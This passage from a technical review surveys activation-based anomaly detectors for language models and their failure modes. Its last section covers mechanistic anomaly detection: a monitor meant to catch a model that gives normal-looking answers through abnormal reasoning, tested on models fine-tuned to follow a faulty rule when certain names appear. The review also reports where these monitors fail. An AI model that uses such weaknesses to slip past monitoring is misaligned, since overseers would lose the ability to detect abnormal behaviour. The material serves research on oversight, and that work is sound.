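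The next table gives Shaheen and Mendelson's AUROCs for both methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. AGNews contains news in four categories, and the table shows the average from using each category as the reference. ROSTD and SNIPS contain commands and requests to virtual assistants. The last four rows are the near-OOD tests, where the reference and the anomalies come from the same dataset.

| Reference and anomalies | Markov score, 2B | Markov score, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
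|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, SST-2 film reviews | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups, IMDB film reviews | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AGNews | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The likelihood ratio detects far-OOD text better than the Markov score does. The difference matters most for the IMDB reviews, where a threshold on the 2B model's Markov score that catches 95% of the reviews would also flag 62% of ordinary newsgroup posts. A likelihood-ratio threshold that catches the same share of reviews would flag fewer than 1% of those posts.

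The Markov score does much better than the likelihood ratio on AGNews. Fine-tuning on one category of news probably makes the model better at predicting news in general, which would lower the ratio for the other categories too. The likelihood ratio does slightly better on ROSTD and SNIPS with the 2B model, and clearly better on SNIPS with the 9B model. The Markov score doesn't require the operator to fine-tune and run a second language model, but it does require a trained SAE for every layer of the first.

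Some of the Markov score's errors on AGNews reflect overlap between categories. With business news as the reference, the technology articles with the most normal scores were mostly about earnings and sales, such as a report of Intel's higher profit. With technology news as the reference, the business articles it missed were often about software or telecoms.

Shaheen and Mendelson also list feature pairs to explain why these articles looked normal. This evidence is weaker because they picked the pairs that added most to each article's anomaly score, which are its least normal pairs. The feature names can also be odd. One feature listed for an article about Microsoft messaging software is named for electron interactions and superconductivity.

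### The breakdown on CLINC150

CLINC150 has 150 supported intents, from banking questions to mechanical instructions, and a set of requests that fit none of them. The Markov score with the 2B model falls to 0.739 on this dataset. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to SAE features being coarser than the intents, so that many different requests activate much the same features. A reference set this broad also contains many feature pairs, so an unsupported request is less likely to produce an unusual pair.

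Keeping only ten features per layer may contribute. On AGNews, ten worked better than 32, 64 or 128, but broad news categories need less detail than CLINC150's 150 intents. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for CLINC150.

The dataset is hard for other ID-only methods too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 7B, the likelihood ratio reached 0.917 on it, compared with 0.994 on ROSTD. A version of Mahalanobis distance that also used the intent label of each supported request reached 0.982. This suggests that activations can separate these requests, but that a detector may need information about how the supported ones are grouped. A bank is much more likely to have intent labels for supported requests than examples of future unsupported ones.

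A larger model may also help. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They compared Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate score that uses a small diffusion model to learn the local structure of the reference activations. Both scores improved with model size, and the gap between them became negligible, when results were averaged over CLINC150 and a test based on SST. With BERT, an older model, the elaborate score was better than Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 but worse on SST.

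Shaheen and Mendelson's Markov score, however, got worse on AGNews, ROSTD and SNIPS with the larger Gemma model, though it improved on CLINC150.

### Pooling token activations

Most detectors reduce a text's token activations to a single vector. Li and colleagues use only the last token, while Shaheen and Mendelson average over all of them. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) argue in *AP-OOD* that averaging can hide anomalies.

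The paper's example uses texts of two tokens, where each token's activation has two numbers. In normal texts, one activation is near (1, 1) and the other is near (−1, −1). In anomalous texts, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The activations average to about (0, 0) in both kinds of text, so no measure of distance between averages can separate them.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which some tokens count more than others. It learns a set of directions w from the reference texts. For each direction, a token with activation z gets a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), where β controls how unequal the weights are. AP-OOD then compares the weighted average of w·z in the new text with the same average over all the reference texts. The anomaly score is based on the sum of the squared differences over all directions. If β is 0 and there are as many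 directions as numbers in an activation, this sum is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance between averages.

In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens in a normal text have w·z values of 2 and −2 and get weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93. In an anomalous text, both values are 0, so the average is also 0. The squared difference between the two averages is about 3.7, which separates texts that looked identical before.

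Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news. The unfamiliar inputs were news from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. These are AUROCs for activations computed from the input text:

| Test inputs | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.690 | 0.975 |
| News from 38 publications | 0.864 | 0.985 |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 |
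| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The gain is largest for news from other publishers. A few tokens, such as a publisher's name or a standard phrase, might identify an article's source, and averaging over a long article would dilute their effect. The paper doesn't report which tokens received the most weight. If they were names or phrases like these, the detector would be detecting the publisher, which may or may not affect the summary's quality.

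The improvement was much smaller on English-to-French translation. Across eight test sets, the average AUROC for input activations rose from 0.710 with Mahalanobis distance to 0.748 with AP-OOD. The version that used activations from the generated translation reached 0.774, but it still accepted 70% of unfamiliar sentences at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ones.

AP-OOD can also learn from examples of anomalies. Its AUROC on the summarisation task rose as Hofmann and colleagues added up to 10,000 general web texts as stand-ins for unfamiliar input. They caution that the choice of these texts affects what the detector learns to flag. They tested AP-OOD mainly on specialised models and on one small general language model, so it's uncertain whether the large gain on news would carry over to a bank's assistant.

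### How smoothly activations change between layers

The methods so far all compare new activations with reference activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) introduced BLOOD, a score that doesn't use this comparison. It measures how much a small change in one layer's activation would alter the next layer's. They hypothesized that training makes the transformations between layers smoother for familiar inputs, so a small change has less effect.

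The score for layer l is

φ_l(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (∂h_{l+1,i} / ∂h_{l,j})²

where h_{l,j} is the j-th number in layer l's activation. If raising one number by 0.01 would change a number in the next layer by 0.02, the derivative is 2 and that pair adds 4 to the score. Computing every derivative would be slow, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the total from 50 pairs of random directions. High scores count as anomalous.

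BLOOD, which scores the steps between a model's layers, was tested on two older transformer models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, fine-tuned on eight classification datasets, with general news text as the anomaly. With ELECTRA, the score for the last step had an average AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.803 for the highest softmax probability. With RoBERTa, the averages were closer, at 0.806 and 0.785. Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but Mahalanobis distance needs reference activations, which an operator may not have for a model that someone else trained.

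BLOOD performed poorly on near-OOD text. With half of the newsgroup topics as the reference and the other half as anomalies, its AUROC was only 0.62 with both models. It was better than the other methods at separating film reviews from Yelp reviews, where the subject changes but the task stays the same, but its AUROCs were only 0.63 and 0.59.

The signal also depends on how training changed the model. Jelenić and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly smoothed the steps between layers for familiar inputs, and on harder tasks could also make them less smooth for unfamiliar ones. When they simplified a patent dataset to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717, while softmax probability's rose from 0.786 to 0.932.

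This makes BLOOD a doubtful choice for a general language model that a bank has prompted but not fine-tuned on its queries. There is no particular reason to expect such a model to process supported queries more smoothly than unsupported ones. BLOOD needs no reference texts to compute a score, but in these tests the model had already been trained on such texts.

### Results by data needed

The table below shows what each method needs. It doesn't rank them, because only two pairs of methods share a model and test data: Mahalanobis distance and the probe, and the Markov score and the likelihood ratio. The near-OOD column also covers different problems. The first four methods were tested on new intents or new categories of news, AP-OOD on another publisher's news, and BLOOD on new discussion topics.

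| Method and model | Data needed | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Llama 2 7B | Reference texts | 0.999 (SST-2 as reference) | 0.671 (Banking77) |
| Linear probe, Llama 2 7B | Reference texts and labelled anomalies | 1.000 (SST-2 as reference) | 0.958 (Banking77, with training anomalies from the same intents) |
| Markov score, Gemma 2 2B | Reference texts, and an SAE for every layer | 0.917–0.985 (20 Newsgroups as reference) | 0.739 (CLINC150) to 0.970 (SNIPS) |
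| Likelihood ratio, Gemma 2 2B | Reference texts, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them | 0.998–0.999 (20 Newsgroups as reference) | 0.77 (AGNews) to 0.975 (SNIPS) |
| AP-OOD, PEGASUS | Reference texts | 0.998–0.999 (dialogues and Reddit posts) | 0.975 (CNN and Daily Mail news) |
| BLOOD, ELECTRA | Model weights, after fine-tuning on the task | 0.774–0.989 (eight reference datasets) | 0.625 (newsgroup topics) |

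## Why do activation scores miss anomalies or rank them backward?

Most failures of activation scores have an identifiable cause. A score may respond to a text's length instead of its content. Anomalies may cluster so tightly that they score as more normal than normal inputs, or the reference data may already contain them. Training may also have removed the information that would have distinguished them. Each problem has a partial remedy at best, and most remedies require some knowledge of which anomalies to expect.

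### Text length

Saghir tested four activation scores on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One of them, Input-D²H, adapts a method for catching errors in generated answers. It combines how widely a text's token activations spread around their average with how much the activations of the most attended tokens shift between layers. It separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. But the spam was about 2.3 times as long on average, and when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

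This procedure, called length matching, sorts all the messages into bins by number of tokens. It then draws equal numbers of normal and anomalous messages from each bin and drops the rest. Take an invented set of 200 messages:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 10 |
| Spam | 10 | 90 |

A score that measured only length would have an AUROC of 0.90 here. Matching the messages by length keeps ten of each kind in each bin, which lowers the AUROC to 0.50 but discards 160 of the 200 messages.

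When Saghir matched the spam data by length for another of the scores, only 30% of the messages remained, or 59 of each kind. The matched result therefore applies only to lengths at which both kinds occur. Saghir also cautions that matching changes which messages are in the test, so the drop doesn't prove that length alone produced the original 0.919.

Matching can raise a score's AUROC as well as lower it. The table shows AUROC before and after matching for spam and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules.

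| Score | What it measures | Jailbreaks | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | Spread of token activations and shifts between layers | 0.836 to 0.455 | 0.919 to 0.530 |
| CED-1C | Distance from the reference texts, adjusted by comparisons with other normal texts | 0.839 to 0.626 | 0.890 to 0.828 |
| Input-TV | How much the distance from the reference varies between layers | 0.300 to 0.533 | 0.528 to 0.805 |
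| Trajectory radius | Distance from the reference on nine summary numbers | 0.765 to 0.850 | 0.828 to 0.848 |

Input-D²H looked like the best of the four monitors on spam before messages were matched for length, but it was the worst afterward. An operator who relied on the unmatched results would have chosen the wrong monitor for messages of similar length.

Length can be a useful cue if, for example, spam really is longer than other messages. But counting tokens takes much less compute than reading activations, and a spammer can write shorter messages. Operators should therefore calculate the AUROC of length alone before concluding that a monitor detects anything more. Length may also explain part of some near-perfect results on far-OOD text, since newsgroup posts are usually much longer than single sentences from film reviews.

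An operator could also set a separate alarm threshold for each range of lengths, using only reference texts. This would stop long but routine complaints from setting off most of the alarms. It wouldn't help much with a score like Input-D²H, which has little signal among texts of equal length.

### When anomalies look more normal than normal inputs

Saghir's own score, the trajectory radius, ranked hateful tweets backward in the earlier example. It uses nine numbers that describe, for example, how much the activations change direction from layer to layer. On tweets of matched length, a linear classifier trained on these numbers with labels reached an AUROC of 0.644, but their Mahalanobis distance from ordinary tweets reached only 0.444.

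The reason is that a group's average distance from the reference depends on its spread as well as its position. Let Z be an activation from the group, ν the group's centre and μ the centre of the reference data. Then

average ‖Z − μ‖² = ‖ν − μ‖² + average ‖Z − ν‖²

This follows from writing Z − μ as (Z − ν) + (ν − μ) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(Z − ν)·(ν − μ), averages to zero because deviations from a group's own centre cancel out. That leaves the squared displacement of the centre plus the spread around it. The same identity holds for Mahalanobis distance once the features are rescaled.

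Suppose there are nine independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on normal inputs. The average squared distance of normal inputs from their mean is then 9. If anomalies are centred 2 units from that mean and have a variance of 0.4 per feature, their average squared distance from it is 2² + 9 × 0.4 = 7.6, so by distance they look more normal on average than the normal inputs. This happens because the anomalies cluster tightly around a point 2 units from the mean, while a typical normal input is about 3 units away.

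Saghir found this pattern in two of four datasets. The table gives the difference between anomalous and normal texts in each part of the average squared distance. ToxicChat contains conversations with a chatbot.

| Dataset | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| HateSpeech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreak | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
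| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

The anomalous group's centre was farther away in every case, but on ToxicChat and HateSpeech the group's smaller spread outweighed the extra distance. Saghir doesn't explain why those groups are tighter. Hateful tweets may resemble each other more than ordinary tweets do, since ordinary tweets can be about almost any subject. The bank could face the same problem if many customers began asking about one unsupported product, because their queries might form a tight cluster within much more varied normal traffic.

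### Equalising the spread

To test whether spread affects the rankings, Saghir moved every anomalous point toward or away from its own group's centre until both groups had the same spread. The factor is

α = √(spread of normal inputs / spread of anomalies)

In the nine-feature example, α is √(9/3.6), or about 1.58, and the anomalies' average rises from 7.6 to 4 + 9 = 13. The table shows how AUROC changed on real data, including Civil Comments, a set of public comments labelled for toxicity.

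| Test set | Original | Equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| HateSpeech | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreak | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Civil Comments | 0.467 | 0.488 |

Equalising clearly improved detection on ToxicChat and HateSpeech but worsened it on spam, where the anomalies' wider spread had been a useful signal. The changes on Jailbreak and Civil Comments were too small to be conclusive. The adjustment explains the failure, but it can't fix a live monitor because it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous.

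On Civil Comments, equalising made the average squared distance larger for toxic comments than for normal ones, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5. This can happen because AUROC measures how often an anomaly scores higher than a normal input, regardless of the margin. If every normal input scores 5, nine anomalies score 4 and a tenth scores 100, the anomalies average 13.6 but the AUROC is 0.1.

Wang and Xiao (2026) show in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, if there are no ties, the change in AUROC from adjusting a score depends on how the adjustment reorders pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The change equals the share of pairs it corrects minus the share it puts in the wrong order. They also prove that no fixed adjustment that changes rankings can help with every kind of anomaly. For example, suppose x scores above y, and the adjustment reverses them.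 If x is the only anomaly and y the only normal input, AUROC falls from 1 to 0. In their experiments on image classifiers, an adjustment that improved detection on validation data consistently made it worse on the target benchmarks.

### How common is reversal, and can an operator correct it?

Saghir's reversal recurred on some new data. The result was 0.467 on Civil Comments, under a plan Saghir fixed before computing the test features, and 0.435 on a test with ironic tweets as the anomalies. The direction was also fairly stable across models. For 19 of the 20 combinations of five language models and four tasks, the result was on the same side of chance as in the original model.

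However, tests on ten other datasets found no further clear reversal. Five gave results above chance and five were inconclusive. The held-out ToxicChat result is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.374 to 0.540. Reversal therefore seems to depend on the particular reference data and anomalies. It also occurs with scores other than Saghir's nine numbers. Nearest-neighbour distance on the final layer's activations, a much more standard score, reached only 0.302 on the same ToxicChat texts.

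If validation data shows that a score ranks anomalies backward, the score can be reversed. This raised the average AUROC across the four original tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, but gave only 0.556 on HateSpeech. It also requires labelled anomalies, and someone who has those would do better to train the linear classifier, which reached 0.644.

A detector can also treat unusually small distances as suspicious. Saghir estimated how common each distance is among the reference texts and gave rare distances a high anomaly score. This raised the AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.468 to 0.502, which is still chance level, and lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691.

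Rescaling the features is more promising but unproven for this problem. When Saghir scaled every feature vector to the same length, the AUROC on Civil Comments rose from 0.467 to 0.521, but the interval still included 0.5. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) use a more flexible version for images. They divide each activation z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and β = 1 gives them all the same length. They choose β from the shape of the reference data alone, and report that this usually works better than fixing β at 0 or 1. They also found that a large average separation between normal and unfamiliar images didn't reliably lead to good detection, which agrees with Saghir's results on text.

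This problem is easier to solve for a stream alarm, which can react when the average distance falls as well as when it rises. In the nine-feature example, suppose a fifth of the traffic is anomalous. The average squared distance is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7.6 = 8.72. If the features are normally distributed, the average over 1,000 non-anomalous inputs has a standard error of about 0.13, so 8.72 is about two standard errors below the expected 9. That is enough to raise suspicion, even though the score ranks individual anomalies backward.

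### Anomalies in the reference data

A below-chance result can also come from a mistake in building the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector for unusual documents that measures how a model's activations respond when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. The detector's AUROC on memos was 0.326. The benchmark counted memos as OOD, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference set contained them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911.

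Scores can also fail because the reference data contains anomalies, which can be checked without retraining the model. In 20 tests on image classifiers, Balachandran deliberately added the anomalies that the scores were meant to detect to the reference data. The better of two distance scores then had AUROCs of 0.25 to 0.78. Removing the anomalies from the reference data, with the same model, raised this to between 0.81 and 1.00. A bank could introduce this problem by accident if it collected its reference queries from live traffic that already included unsupported requests. It could test for this by refitting the score without the suspect queries and checking whether those queries then score much higher.

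Clean data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In 19 tests without this contamination, a classifier trained with labels on the detector's signals reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. ID-only scores usually came within 0.1 of the classifier's AUROC, but on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware they reached only 0.595, compared with the classifier's 0.882.

Balachandran explains the gap mathematically. Suppose anomalies differ from normal inputs by a shift Δ in the average activation, and both groups have the covariance Σ. If the reference data follows a normal distribution, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends only on the size of the shift, √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), and not on its direction. A score fitted only to in-distribution data can't learn the direction of Δ the way a classifier trained with labels can, so random variation in hundreds of irrelevant directions can hide a shift in the one that matters.

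### Information lost in training

In the cases so far, the activations contained the relevant information but the score used it badly. Training can also remove that information. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) showed this by measuring Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa's activations before and after fine-tuning the model to classify texts. The table shows average AUROC for detecting new classes and background shift, where the labels stay the same but the texts come from another source.

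| Type of shift | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Background shift | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning helped the model separate classes, which also made new classes easier to detect. To find out what the model lost, Chen and colleagues trained probes at several points while fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify SST-2 film reviews. Later probes were worse at recovering sentence length and detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Over the same period, film reviews from IMDB became harder to detect.

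This is partly the length problem again. The IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and the SST-2 reviews 19, so a token counter could replace some of what the model lost, but not the information about word order.

Chen and colleagues also tried to protect the original features during fine-tuning. The most effective method trained the output layer first and the rest of the model afterward. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, it reduced the share of background-shifted texts that passed from 81% to 60%. With the model that had not been fine-tuned, only 30% passed. Their preferred remedy, GNOME, therefore uses both the fine-tuned model and the original. It computes the distance in each, rescales the two distances to be comparable, and averages them. Across both kinds of shift, the share of anomalies that passed was 8 percentage points lower than with the best existing method.

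Later work explains why this loss should be worst in models with a narrow purpose. In a classifier for microscope images of colon tissue, every training image is a microscope slide. Knowing this doesn't help to tell one tissue from another, so training gives the network no reason to represent it. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for an idealised learner that keeps as little information as its task allows. Let x_d be the features that identify the type of image, and assume they are independent of the features that identify the class. The learner's representation z then satisfies

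I(x_d; z) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nothing in z would distinguish a slide from a holiday photograph.

Real networks are less extreme. For the colon classifier, the table shows the percentage of ordinary images flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. ReAct is a score that caps unusually large activations, and DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision model from Meta.

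| Detector | Unrelated images | Unseen tissue types |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| ReAct | 61.2% | 39.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Nearest neighbour in DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 0.0% | 67.4% |
| DINOv2 filter, then ReAct | 0.7% | 40.6% |

ReAct did worse on plainly unrelated images, such as digits and street scenes, than on new kinds of colon tissue. Mahalanobis distance did much better on the unrelated images, so the classifier must have kept some information about image type. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the mutual information directly.

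The last row of the table is their remedy, a filter followed by ReAct. The filter compares each image with the training images in DINOv2's activations, using a threshold that 99% of the training images pass. ReAct then checks the images that pass the filter, using the classifier's own activations. The filter needs a second model and flags at least about 1% of ordinary images. It also works poorly when the training data contains outliers. One dataset of rock photographs included a marble countertop, and the threshold had to be so loose that a filter followed by nearest-neighbour distance still flagged 52.5% of ordinary images.

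In a later paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) avoid running two models in deployment by training the classifier to also predict the part of DINOv2's activations that doesn't separate the classes. Across eight narrow datasets, this lowered the false-alarm rate of Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% on unrelated images and from 70.1% to 59.1% on unseen classes, which is still far too high for most uses.

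Fine-tuning can cause the same loss in a general-purpose model. Mahalanobis distance in the original DINOv2 had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on unrelated images, but fine-tuning on the narrow datasets raised it to 22.3%. A bank that only prompts a general language model probably avoids most of this problem. If it fine-tunes the model to sort queries into 38 intents, it would be sensible to keep a monitor on the original model as well.

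### Do these scores measure novelty at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived because distance and confidence scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose.

In one experiment, a network was trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, since nothing in training had required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence scores can also flag normal images and miss anomalous ones. A classifier is unsure about ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, although they come from the same data it trained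 on. It is about as confident on close-up images of striped textures, which belong to none of its classes, as on normal photographs.

Li, Lu and colleagues separate two sources of error in distance scores. The first is overlap between the features of normal and unfamiliar images. To measure it, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both and called its remaining errors irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The second source is irrelevant features. When they kept only the directions most useful for detecting a particular set of anomalies, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which anomalies to expect.

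They also reject the usual fixes. An ensemble of models can measure uncertainty about the model's weights, but that uncertainty shrinks as normal training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. Training on examples of anomalies works only if later anomalies resemble them. For example, a network that learned to reject cups and skyscrapers also rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters or mice. Training a model to be unsure about a broad set of outliers lowered its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%, which makes the method a poor choice for an operator who wants the service to handle such inputs.

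Modelling the normal data perfectly wouldn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is anomalous are proportional to

p(x | anomalous) / p(x | normal)

The best anomaly score is the ratio of an input's probability density among anomalies to its density among normal inputs, but reference data only lets us estimate the density among normal inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with normal values centred on 0 and anomalies centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the normal values would rank inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by value gives 0.92, because the anomalies are shifted upward.

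But if the anomalies in the same example were centred on −2 instead, ranking by value would give an AUROC of 0.08, while distance from 0 would still give 0.86. An ID-only score loses some accuracy on each particular anomaly but works in more than one direction. That can be a reasonable choice for an operator who doesn't know what will change, provided the shift is large compared with normal variation.

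*Domain Feature Collapse* gives a more practical answer, which is to use broader features. The colon classifier's features were poor at detecting unrelated images, but a distance score on broader features detected them almost perfectly without any examples of anomalies. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but it doesn't help enough with near-OOD images. Even with labels, a classifier using features from the largest DINOv2 model had an error of more than 5% on these images. A sparse autoencoder can't fix this if the network never represented the difference in its activations.

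The argument is therefore convincing against any claim to detect novelty in general, but weaker against a monitor built to detect a specified kind of shift. A monitor that reads a task model's own features is best placed to detect shifts that affect something the model needs for its task, such as a jump in sales for a sales forecaster. Chronos rescales its inputs, so if a faulty sensor doubled every reading, such a monitor would miss the fault, and the operator would have to check the raw values to notice it.

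## Can activations reveal abnormal processing of ordinary-looking inputs?

Activations can reveal abnormal processing in some models, but most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave. A model can give an ordinary answer to an ordinary question and still reach it in an unusual way. Suppose the bank's assistant normally answers questions about transfer fees from its instructions, but in one conversation repeats a figure that the customer suggested. If the figure is right, neither the question nor the answer looks wrong, but the assistant may repeat a wrong figure when another customer suggests one. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag such cases from the model's internal processing.

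### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the information it has. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model might predict a diamond on camera because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in both cases.

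The proposal is to collect trusted cases in which the diamond really stays, and find an explanation of how the model's weights produce the prediction in those cases. When the model makes the same prediction for a new input, a detector checks whether that explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, the model has reached its prediction for some other reason, and the detector raises an alarm. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation", so experiments have mostly used statistics of activations instead.

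Detecting abnormal processing is different from detecting unusual inputs. If a customer reports a lost card in unfamiliar slang, the input is unusual, but the assistant may still process it normally. A perfect mechanistic detector would then flag only the message from the customer who suggests a transfer fee, an ordinary input that the assistant processes abnormally.

Such a detector could still raise false alarms about rare but legitimate reasons. ARC allows for a small share ε of bad cases in the trusted data, so the detector has to flag any reason that accounts for less than that share. With ε at 1%, it would flag a sound way of answering that occurred in only 0.5% of trusted cases. It might also flag a new defence against a robber if the trusted data contained no robberies. ARC suggests comparing several sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence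 affects both by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a robber has to tamper with each one.

### Alice, Bob and a faulty rule

Researchers seldom know which internal process a model used for a natural input, so they train models to have two. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a person's name. One type asks whether that person thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. They trained the models to answer correctly when the question contains one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The faulty rule still gives the right answer to some questions.

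The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A good detector had to give the Bob cases higher scores without flagging the Alice cases for being hard or having new names.

Johnston and colleagues tried two settings. In the online setting, the detector learns only from trusted data and scores each new case separately. An operator who wanted to stop the first bad answer would need this kind of detector. In the offline setting, the detector can also use the whole batch of test cases, without labels showing which are anomalous. A bank could use an offline detector to review a week of stored conversations.

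The best offline score was quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data has variance 1 in every direction, then identifies directions in which the test data varies more. If many anomalies differ from normal cases in the same way, the test data will have high variance in the direction that separates the two groups. The score is a compromise between Mahalanobis distance, which weights every rescaled direction equally, and distance along the direction with the most extra variance.

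Suppose there are 100 independent directions, and half of the test cases are anomalies centred 4 standard deviations from the normal mean along one of them. Squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 for normal cases, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 116 for anomalies, so the two groups overlap heavily. Along the informative direction alone, the averages are 1 for normal cases and 17 for anomalies. The test data has a variance of 5 in that direction and 1 in all the others, so the method can find the direction without labels. An online score can't do this because it has only trusted data.

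The table compares quantum entropy with local outlier factor, an online score based on whether an activation lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours. All figures are AUROCs for scores combined across layers. NLI questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, and SciQ contains science questions.

| Task | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
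|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (four tasks for Mistral, five for Llama) | 1.000 | 0.993–0.999 | 1.000 | 0.915–1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.488 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.386 | 0.572 |
| Mean over tasks | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.762 |

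Detection was almost perfect on arithmetic but unreliable elsewhere, especially with Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

However, Llama's averages somewhat understate how well detection works. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, NLI and SciQ questions, so there was no abnormal processing to detect. Without those three tasks, its offline mean would be about 0.90. On the population questions, though, Llama did learn the faulty rule, and the detector still did little better than chance. SciQ was also a poor test because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test cases looked very different from the trusted data.

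### Detecting the process or the name

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, reports that a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on it. But that detector could succeed by detecting the word "Alice" in the prompt. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did better only on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and it did much worse on many other tasks.

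Adding names may not have solved the problem completely. Mistral didn't learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet quantum entropy still separated the two groups of names perfectly on that task, so the detector must have used some other difference. During fine-tuning, the model may have learned to represent which group a name belongs to, even on tasks where it didn't use the group to choose an answer.

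However, the detectors did more than pick out wrong answers. Quantum entropy on Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method give the same answer, compared with 0.964 where they differ. When the answers match, checking the output can't reveal which method was used. This is the study's best result for the original idea, although a signal from the names could also produce it.

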